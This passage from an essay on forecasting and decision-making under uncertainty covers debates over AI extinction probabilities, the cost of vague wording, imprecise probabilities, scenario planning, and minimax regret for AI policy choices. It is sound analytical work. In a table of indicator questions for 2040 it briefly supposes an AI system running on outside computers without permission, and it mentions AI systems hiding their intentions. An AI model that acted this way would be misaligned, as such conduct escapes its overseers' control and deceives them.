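*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts themselves. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and they recommend policies that would help even if the risk were "negligible". Readers may reasonably ask how large the increase would be and how small a risk must be to count as negligible.

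A decision can also imply a probability. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion. A government that compares only expected costs should pay if the chance of the disaster is above 1%. If it refuses, it is acting as if the chance were lower, even if no official has named a figure. The refusal implies only an upper limit, and the government may have other reasons to refuse, such as fairness to the people who would bear the cost. Another is Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That political principle is defensible, but it is not evidence that the risk is small.

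The economist Tyler Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, argued that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, and that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI either. He recommended "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario is unlikely and extinction is one distant possibility among many. He concluded that "we should take the plunge".

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander replied that it is a fallacy to conclude that things will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would be reassured by not knowing what would happen next. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving each a 1% chance wouldn't make people any safer. The same goes for AI, because a loss of control can be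 likely even if each route to it is unlikely.

Alexander's version leaves out Cowen's claim that the stable period most Americans have known is ending anyway, so "ongoing stasis" isn't available and people may as well get the benefits of AI. This argument is better than the bare fallacy, but it relies on forecasts. Cowen expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably, thinks AI could prolong American dominance, and rules out international agreement. If nobody can predict the effects of AI, those judgements are doubtful too. And even if some upheaval is certain, a country can still choose between a faster and a slower one.

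Alexander makes the opposite mistake when he says that total uncertainty about a statement means a probability of 50%. Someone totally uncertain about all five answers to the 2040 question would have to give each one 50%, which adds up to 250%. If nobody knows whether something is dangerous, that is no reason to call it either probably dangerous or probably safe.

### What vague words cost

Vague words can be misread, though people who prefer them to numbers often say that a figure such as 23% claims more precision than anyone has. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the plan about a 30% chance, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote this thought people would read it as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement.

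Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, who tell that story, measured what such vagueness costs. They took 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions from the Good Judgment Project and rounded them to imitate verbal categories. With three categories, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%, the middle of the top third. They then compared the Brier scores before and after. These are the median increases in error:

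| Forecasters | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 55% | 142% |

Rounding the superforecasters' estimates into seven categories raised their error by a mean of 40%. The typical superforecaster could usefully distinguish about 11 levels of probability. Education and skill with numbers made little difference to how finely people could judge probabilities, but an hour of probability training helped.

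This refutes the general claim that personal judgements are too crude for numbers, but it does not show that anyone can tell a 3% chance of losing control of AI from a 6% chance. The forecasters made predictions about subjects such as elections and economic growth, on average 76 days before the questions closed. The study also can't test very small probabilities. For the logarithmic score, Friedman and colleagues had to change every 0% to 1%, which removes the differences that people argue about in the case of extinction. When they rounded the whole group's most extreme forecasts, moving anything below about 14% to the middle of that range, the median score improved slightly, which suggests that most people who said "almost impossible" had been a little too sure.

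Even without a base rate, grouping different beliefs under one word loses information. If the lowest of seven categories is "remote" and covers everything up to 14%, a superforecaster who puts extinction at 0.4% and an AI expert who puts it at 3% will use the same word. Readers then can't see their roughly eightfold disagreement, which could determine how much a government should spend.

### Giving a range

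A single number also doesn't show how much the forecaster knows. In his Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Alexander says it doesn't have to. The chance of heads is 50% both for a fair coin and for one suspected of being biased in an unknown direction. The number gives the likelihood of each outcome, and anyone who wants to know about the evidence can ask the forecaster.

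But people who act on a forecast need that information, because evidence changes the forecast for the suspect coin but not for the fair one. Suppose the suspect coin lands on its favoured side 80% of the time. After one toss comes up heads, the chance of heads on the next toss rises to 68%, while for the fair coin it stays at 50%. A government might wait for more evidence when its situation resembles the suspect coin, and see no point in waiting when it resembles the fair one.

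The statistician Peter Walley and the philosopher James Joyce defend the theory of imprecise probability, which represents a person's belief as a set of probabilities, often a range, so that the forecast itself can express a lack of knowledge. Joyce argues that when there is little evidence, a single probability is more precise than the evidence supports. Walley explains the ends of the range as prices. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if AI stalls. Someone whose range for a stall is 5% to 20% would buy the ticket for up to $5, sell it for $20 or more, and refuse to trade at prices in between. This answers Ramsey's argument, because a person who refuses such trades can't be caught in a combination of bets that is certain to lose. It also gives a precise form to Kay's advice to turn down most bets.

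The cost is that a range may not rank the options. The invented estimates for losing control of AI by 2040 came to 0.4% using only the superforecasters' figures and 10.8% using only the experts'. Count a loss of control as a harm of 100 units, and compare three policies by their expected harm plus their cost:

| Policy | If the chance is 0.4% | If the chance is 10.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.40 | 10.80 |
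| Mild rule, which costs 0.02 and cuts the chance by a tenth | 0.38 | 9.74 |
| Strict rule, which costs 2 and halves the chance | 2.20 | 7.40 |

The mild rule is better than doing nothing across the whole range, so choosing it over doing nothing doesn't require a more precise estimate. The strict rule is the worst choice at the low end of the range and the best at the high end, so the range isn't enough to decide whether to adopt it.

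A forecaster who replaces a range with its midpoint is stating a single probability again and should defend it as one. Friedman and colleagues use the midpoint, reasoning that a probability equally likely to lie anywhere in a range has an expected value equal to the middle. This assumes the forecaster knows how belief is spread within the range. Here the ordinary midpoint is 5.6%, which favours the strict rule, but the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 2.1%, which favours the mild one.

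Ranges have two further drawbacks. Their ends are also precise numbers, so the forecaster has to explain why the range starts at 0.4% and not at 0.1%. Ranges can also be slow to narrow as evidence comes in. If an observation is five times as probable when people are going to lose control as when they are not, 0.4% becomes 2% and 10.8% becomes 38%. Both ends have moved up, but the odds at the top are still 30 times the odds at the bottom. A range that covers everything between 0 and 100% can't be narrowed by any such evidence. That is close to the complete ignorance that Norton describes. A useful range therefore has to leave out values that the forecaster has some reason to reject.

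### Reporting the number

A forecaster should give a figure when somebody has to make a decision that depends on it, and should say "I don't know" freely when nobody does. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to publish their method and evidence alongside the figure, which is good advice whether or not one accepts the rest of their argument. For the 2040 question, a report might begin like this:

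"The chance that people lose control of AI by 2040 is about 4%, though it could reasonably be from 0.4% to 11%. The estimate multiplies the probabilities of three steps, averaging AI experts' and superforecasters' figures for each. The low end uses only the superforecasters' figures, and the high end only the experts'. Most of the spread comes from the last step, whether people keep control if change is rapid, where nobody has a track record."

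The report should also define the event being forecast. Metaculus forecasters once gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question was only about exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it meant little for policy.

The forecaster next states what would change the estimate. Under the invented likelihoods given earlier, a reliable test of whether AI systems hide their intentions would lower the 4% to about 2% if it arrived by 2030, and its absence would raise the estimate to about 5%. Stating this in advance lets readers check later whether the forecaster kept to it. It also lets them learn from changes in the estimate even if they distrust its level. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* recounts that in the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Metaculus forecast of an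 invasion rose from 34% to 45% and then to 70%, while news headlines said that Russia probably wouldn't invade, or that it would not. Readers of the forecast could see the estimate rising, though one success proves little about forecasts for 2040.

Finally, the forecaster should say what the number can be used for, since listeners may otherwise interpret it in their own way. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that figure was about a thousand times too high for an optimist. A range of 0.4% to 11% supports any precaution that would be justified at 0.4%, and counts against one that would be justified only above 11%. For precautions that fall in between, including the strict rule, the forecaster should say that the estimate can't decide the question.

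## Choosing an action without agreed probabilities

Governments and companies often have to act on probability ranges as wide as 0.4% to 11%. Since the 1950s, planners have worked out ways to compare actions without first agreeing on how likely each future is.

### From nuclear war to the oil shock

After the Second World War, analysts at RAND, a research organisation founded by the US Air Force, tried to calculate the best strategy for a nuclear war. According to *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020), the analysts' first attempt called for a fleet of ageing bombers that would carry no bombs and serve only to overwhelm Soviet air defences. Their model left out many important factors, and they had no past nuclear wars to check it against. The RAND physicist Herman Kahn proposed inventing the missing cases. He wrote hypothetical chains of events that could lead to war, so that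 policymakers could reason from what he called "ersatz experience" as they would from history.

Ian Wilson at General Electric and Pierre Wack at Shell brought scenarios into business. Kahn's scenarios had been paths, but theirs described the state of the world at a later date, according to Millett's *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (2009). Harvard Business Review (2013) reports that Shell brought Wack in to get senior executives' attention.

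Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, describes an early set for Shell's French company that combined two uncertainties: how much natural gas there would be, and whether France would open up its oil market. The four resulting scenarios didn't help managers make decisions because they only repeated uncertainties the managers already knew about. Wack then began to look for "predetermined elements", the consequences of things that have already happened. For example, when heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, people can be confident that the water will reach the cities downstream within days. In the oil market, demand was rising fast and spare capacity was running out. Some of the countries with the largest reserves already earned more than they could usefully spend, so they would do better to leave oil in the ground.

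In September 1972 Wack's team showed Shell's top managers two families of scenarios. In one, oil supply was disrupted around 1975 and prices rose steeply. In the other, business went on roughly as before, but only under conditions that the planners expected managers to find incredible. One version needed large discoveries in every oil region, producers willing to pump oil for money they couldn't use, and no wars or accidents. In 1973, before the oil shock that autumn, the team revised the scenarios and added two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too soon. By Wack's estimate, no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres were acting on the 1972 scenarios when the shock came.

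Wack was describing his own success 12 years later, and part of it came from ordinary forecasting. He writes that the disruption scenarios emerged as "the most likely outcome". Shell's exploration staff also gave each oil region a 30% chance of supplying the reserves it would need, and thought it very unlikely that all of them would. With three independent regions, the chance of all three doing so would be under 3%.

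### Why the founders refused probabilities

Wack insisted that nobody should assign probabilities to scenarios. He thought Shell's managers relied on numerical forecasts instead of thinking, and that they would treat a scenario with a probability as another forecast. They would then prepare for the most likely scenario and ignore the rest, even though an unlikely one might matter most. The planners who followed Wack also had a practical reason, according to Millett: teams can usually agree on which scenarios are plausible but rarely on how probable they are. Shell also objected that probabilities require a complete list of outcomes, which nobody can write for the distant future, as Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde explain in *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*.

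Wilson's team at General Electric used probabilities, though he later gave them up. Millett defends them, having run more than 100 scenario projects, mostly with software that calculates probabilities. In his experience, teams supposed to treat all scenarios equally come to favour the ones they like. Assigning probabilities forces them to consider likely scenarios they find unattractive and to explain their assumptions.

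Millett's argument is stronger where people can give reasons for their probabilities. Some of Wack's followers tell planners to treat all scenarios as equally likely, which itself assigns probabilities. But Wack was right that people can discuss a scenario usefully before they agree on how likely it is, and a team that starts with probabilities may never get to that discussion.

### Building a set of scenarios

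The usual method today has eight steps. Derbyshire and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary mining company that supplies metals for electric car batteries:

1. Choose a question and a date. The company wants to know what it will be worth in five years.
2. List the forces that could affect the answer, such as electricity prices and the number of charging stations.
3. Group related forces and trace each group to one outcome, such as the number of electric cars sold.
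4. Give each outcome two extreme but plausible values, here 20 million and 100 million cars.
5. Keep the two most uncertain outcomes. The other one is the interest rate, at −2% or 15%.
6. Combine the values into four worlds, such as one with few electric cars and high interest rates.
7. List the main features of each world.
8. Write a story of how each world comes about.

The fourth step may widen people's thinking less than planners hope. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment about Covid deaths and the British housing market. People asked for extreme but "plausible" values gave similar answers to people asked for extreme but "probable" ones. Those asked for "surprising" values gave more extreme answers, so planners who want a wide range should ask for surprising values.

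In *The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations built five scenarios from two main uncertainties. One is whether AI speeds up its own development or progress levels off, and the other is whether a single actor dominates or many compete. Each scenario has two endings.

In the scenario "Plateau", AI progress seems to stall. Developers run out of good training data, and investors lose interest. In 2027 the leading company takes a risk on a training run with five times the computing power used for any earlier public model. In one ending, the gains are modest, AI shares crash, and by 2029 cheap AI tools are part of ordinary life. In the other, the training run succeeds, and a rival publishes a similar model for anyone to download. Hackers remove its safeguards, and a wave of automated attacks hits shops, logistics companies and local governments.

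A government can test a policy of supporting downloadable models against both endings of "Plateau". The policy does well in the first, where the models keep prices low, but badly in the second, where hackers use them in attacks. Banning the models would avoid that harm, but in another scenario, "Big AI", the United States restricts them and a handful of companies become too powerful for governments to challenge. Spending on computer security helps in both endings of "Plateau" and makes it safer to allow downloadable models. A planner can conclude this without estimating how likely any ending is.

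The set is less useful for tracking events. In "Plateau", progress has flattened by late 2026, but it actually sped up that year. Although a stall could still come later, the scenario should lose some credibility, and without probabilities readers can't record how much.

### What the evidence amounts to

Large companies have used scenario planning for half a century, but surprisingly little evidence supports it. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) searched for experiments on whether it changes managers' judgement and found three, all with students. In one, business students became less confident in their estimates after using scenarios; in another, psychology students became more confident. In the third, Meissner and Wulf (2013) found that scenario planning made 252 management students less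 swayed by how a choice was presented. It also improved their decisions more than standard strategy tools did, by the students' own ratings.

Phadnis and colleagues then ran day-long workshops at three American transport agencies, where experts judged real investments in roads, railways and ports. Average confidence hardly changed. Experts who worked through a single scenario tended to revise their judgements to fit it. Of the judgements they changed, 63% moved in favour of the investment when it suited the scenario, and 69% moved against it when it was wasteful in that scenario. In the third workshop, 27 experts compared all the scenarios and then moved towards more flexible plans. The share of recommendations for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%.

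The study had no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. Flexibility also costs money, and the study can't show whether these experts would have been right to pay for it. The results support using several scenarios instead of one, but they don't show that companies that use scenarios make better decisions. Scenarios have inflated people's probability estimates in experiments, which is a reason to be careful even when using several.

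### Starting from the decision

RAND researchers developed robust decision making, a more mathematical way to compare actions across many futures. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes propose that planners ask which actions today would serve our long-term interests, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring. Analysts start with a plan, use a computer to test it under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, and look for what the failures have in common. They then change the plan and test it again. The results show what someone would have to believe to prefer one option to another.

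*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how a water agency in Southern California used the method. The agency's 2005 plan took no account of climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases, and in about 120 of them the cost was at least 20% above the original estimate. These failures mostly required a combination of much less rain, less of it soaking into the ground, and a larger than expected effect of climate change on imported water. If the agency kept the same plan but checked supply and demand every five years and corrected any large gap, failures fell to about 30. The agency chose a version with some extra early investment, which failed in 25 cases. According to Lempert and colleagues, even customers who doubted climate change supported this version.

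Nobody knows how likely each case is, so those 25 failures don't mean a 12.5% chance of failure. Someone also has to choose the range of assumptions, and a range that is too narrow will make a plan look safer than it is. But the agency learned which conditions to watch for and found a cheap change that helped in most cases.

### Three options for 2040

The same approach works on a small scale for the 2040 question. Suppose a government has three options. It can wait and respond to problems as they appear. It can hedge by paying for tests of AI systems, emergency plans and help for people who lose their jobs. Or it can go all in and reorganise the economy and the state for rapid change. The table gives each option an invented score (higher is better) in four scenarios, leaving out "none of these".

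| Option | Stall | Gradual spread | Rapid, in control | Rapid, not in control | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 90 | 80 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Hedge | 80 | 75 | 65 | 55 | 15 |
| All in | 40 | 50 | 70 | 70 | 50 |

Regret is the gap between an option's score and the best score available in that scenario. If AI stalls, a government that went all in scores 40 when it could have scored 90 by waiting, so its regret is 50. Under the minimax regret rule, the government chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Hedging wins by a wide margin because its regret is never more than 15.

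This rule makes no use of probabilities, so it could recommend a poor bet. To check, let r be the total chance of rapid change, and suppose that the two slow scenarios are equally likely and so are the two rapid ones. The expected scores are:

wait = 85 − 70r

hedge = 77.5 − 17.5r

all in = 45 + 25r

Hedging beats waiting when r, the probability of rapid change, is above 7.5/52.5, or about 14%, and beats going all in when r is below 32.5/42.5, or about 76%. A sceptic who puts r at 20% and a worried person who puts it at 70% should therefore both hedge.

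They don't even need to agree on whether people would stay in control. If r is between about 22% and 62%, hedging has the highest expected score no matter how anyone divides the probability within each pair. This helps because control is the part of the question where no group of forecasters has a track record.

Hedging also remains the best option after the earlier update on benchmark results. Without "none of these", that update raised the forecaster's probability of rapid change from 50% to 71%, and hedging's lead over going all in shrank from nine points to less than one.

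### What the result depends on

People need to agree roughly on the scores before they can agree to hedge, and they might not. Some think that modest precautions would be almost useless against AI systems that people can't control. If hedging scores 10 in that scenario instead of 55, its largest regret rises to 60, and going all in becomes the best choice under minimax regret. The range of probabilities in which hedging has the best expected score shrinks to between 25% and 50%. Someone who thinks extinction is incomparably worse than any other outcome would put huge negative numbers in that scenario's column, and small differences in how well each option prevents extinction would then outweigh everything else.

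The scores also leave out any effect the government's choice may have on which scenario happens. If waiting makes a loss of control more likely, waiting is a worse option than its scores in the table imply.

Another weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the winner. Suppose an official proposes an emergency shutdown of all large AI systems, which scores 110 where people would otherwise lose control and 0 in every other scenario. Its largest regret is 90, so the government rejects it. But hedging is now 55 points behind the best score in one scenario, while going all in is never more than 50 behind, so the rule switches to going all in. The expected scores of the original three options haven't changed, and the shutdown never has the highest expected score when the pairs are equally likely. The rule would also favour hedging over waiting even if rapid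 change had a one-in-a-million chance. Anyone who uses minimax regret should therefore check it against expected scores, as above.

Leaving out a scenario can matter as much as adding an option. For example, a government might use emergency powers meant for AI against its political opponents. If waiting scores 90 in that case, hedging 15 and going all in 10, the largest regrets become 70 for waiting, 75 for hedging and 80 for going all in, so waiting is narrowly the best choice by that measure. Hedging still has the highest expected score if this scenario gets the 10% that the forecaster originally gave to "none of these" and the other probabilities stay the same. It scores 63, and the other two options score about 54.

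### Attaching short-range questions to scenarios

Scoblic and Tetlock want to combine scenario planning with forecasting because they think scenarios give a view too broad to act on and forecasts give one that is too narrow. Forecasters can estimate the chance of a deadly clash in the South China Sea this year, but policymakers want to know how much of a threat China will be in 20 years. Scoblic and Tetlock say that even the best forecasters do little better than random guessing by three to five years ahead.

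Planners can attach a cluster of short-range questions to each scenario. Each question must be clear enough that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. Good forecasters then estimate the answers, and planners watch whether the estimates in a cluster move together.

Scoblic and Tetlock apply this to four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, which range from "Triumphant" to "Imploding". For "Triumphant China", they suggest asking whether China would control the island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its state television network would overtake Voice of America among African viewers. If the forecast probability of China controlling the island rose from 10% to 20%, the US Navy would want to know at once, but only a similar shift across the whole cluster of questions would justify rethinking national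 strategy.

Whether China's growth would exceed 10% was a poor choice of question because its economy was already too large and mature for that to be likely in any scenario. Suppose the chance was 5% if China was on the way to triumph and 1% if not. A "yes" would have been strong evidence of triumph, but the much likelier "no" has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.99, or 0.96, and would barely change the odds.

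For the 2040 question, clusters might include:

| Scenario | Question for the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| Stall | Did the five largest builders of data centres spend less in 2028 than in 2027? |
| Gradual spread | Do official surveys show that under half of large American firms use AI in most departments? |
| Rapid, in control | Have the United States and China signed a treaty that lets inspectors into AI data centres? |
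| Rapid, not in control | Has a leading AI company confirmed that one of its systems ran on outside computers for a week without permission? |

Each cluster would need several more questions with different causes, since five questions about spending would mostly measure the same thing.

RAND and the forecasting site Metaculus have since turned the proposal into a procedure. In Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman's *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, planners break each scenario into the forces behind it and the signals that would reveal them. They then write questions about the signals and keep the most informative ones. When a question resolves in a surprising way, they revise the scenarios.

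Planners in Wack's tradition can object that probabilities will draw attention back to the most likely scenario, and can point out that questions drawn from existing scenarios won't help anyone anticipate a future that nobody has described. Wack thought forecasts fail just when people need them most, because forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will resemble today. Forecasters complain that scenarios are vague, that there is no consistent evidence of their benefits, and that a good story makes people mistake plausibility for probability.

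Question clusters address much of the forecasters' complaint, because the questions are precise and anyone can score the answers. They address Wack's complaint less well, because revising the scenarios after a surprise helps only if one of the questions covers that surprise. Nobody can score the link between a cluster and its scenario until 2040 or 2050. *AI 2027* has the same problem, since people can check its early predictions but not its ending.

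### When the exact probability matters

Sometimes no option does well across the whole range of estimates. In the earlier example of mild and strict rules on AI, the strict rule becomes the better choice once the chance of losing control passes about 5%. The forecaster's combined estimate was 4%, but giving the experts more weight on the question of control raised it to 5.6%, which reverses the choice.

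Choosing the wrong rule would do little harm if the true figure were close to 5%, because the two rules do about equally well there. At 5.6%, the mild rule loses only about a quarter of a point more than the strict one, but at 10.8% it loses 2.3 points more. A government should therefore pay for a better estimate if there is a real chance that the estimate will be far from 5%, and otherwise should choose a rule without one.

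The government can also look for an option that isn't on the list. Like the water agency, it could adopt the mild rule now, prepare the strict one, and agree in advance which answers to a cluster of questions would bring the strict rule into force. This works if the warning comes early enough to act on. If people could lose control of AI within weeks and without clear warning, the government has to decide now whether to adopt the strict rule, and that decision depends on whether the chance is 2% or 10%.
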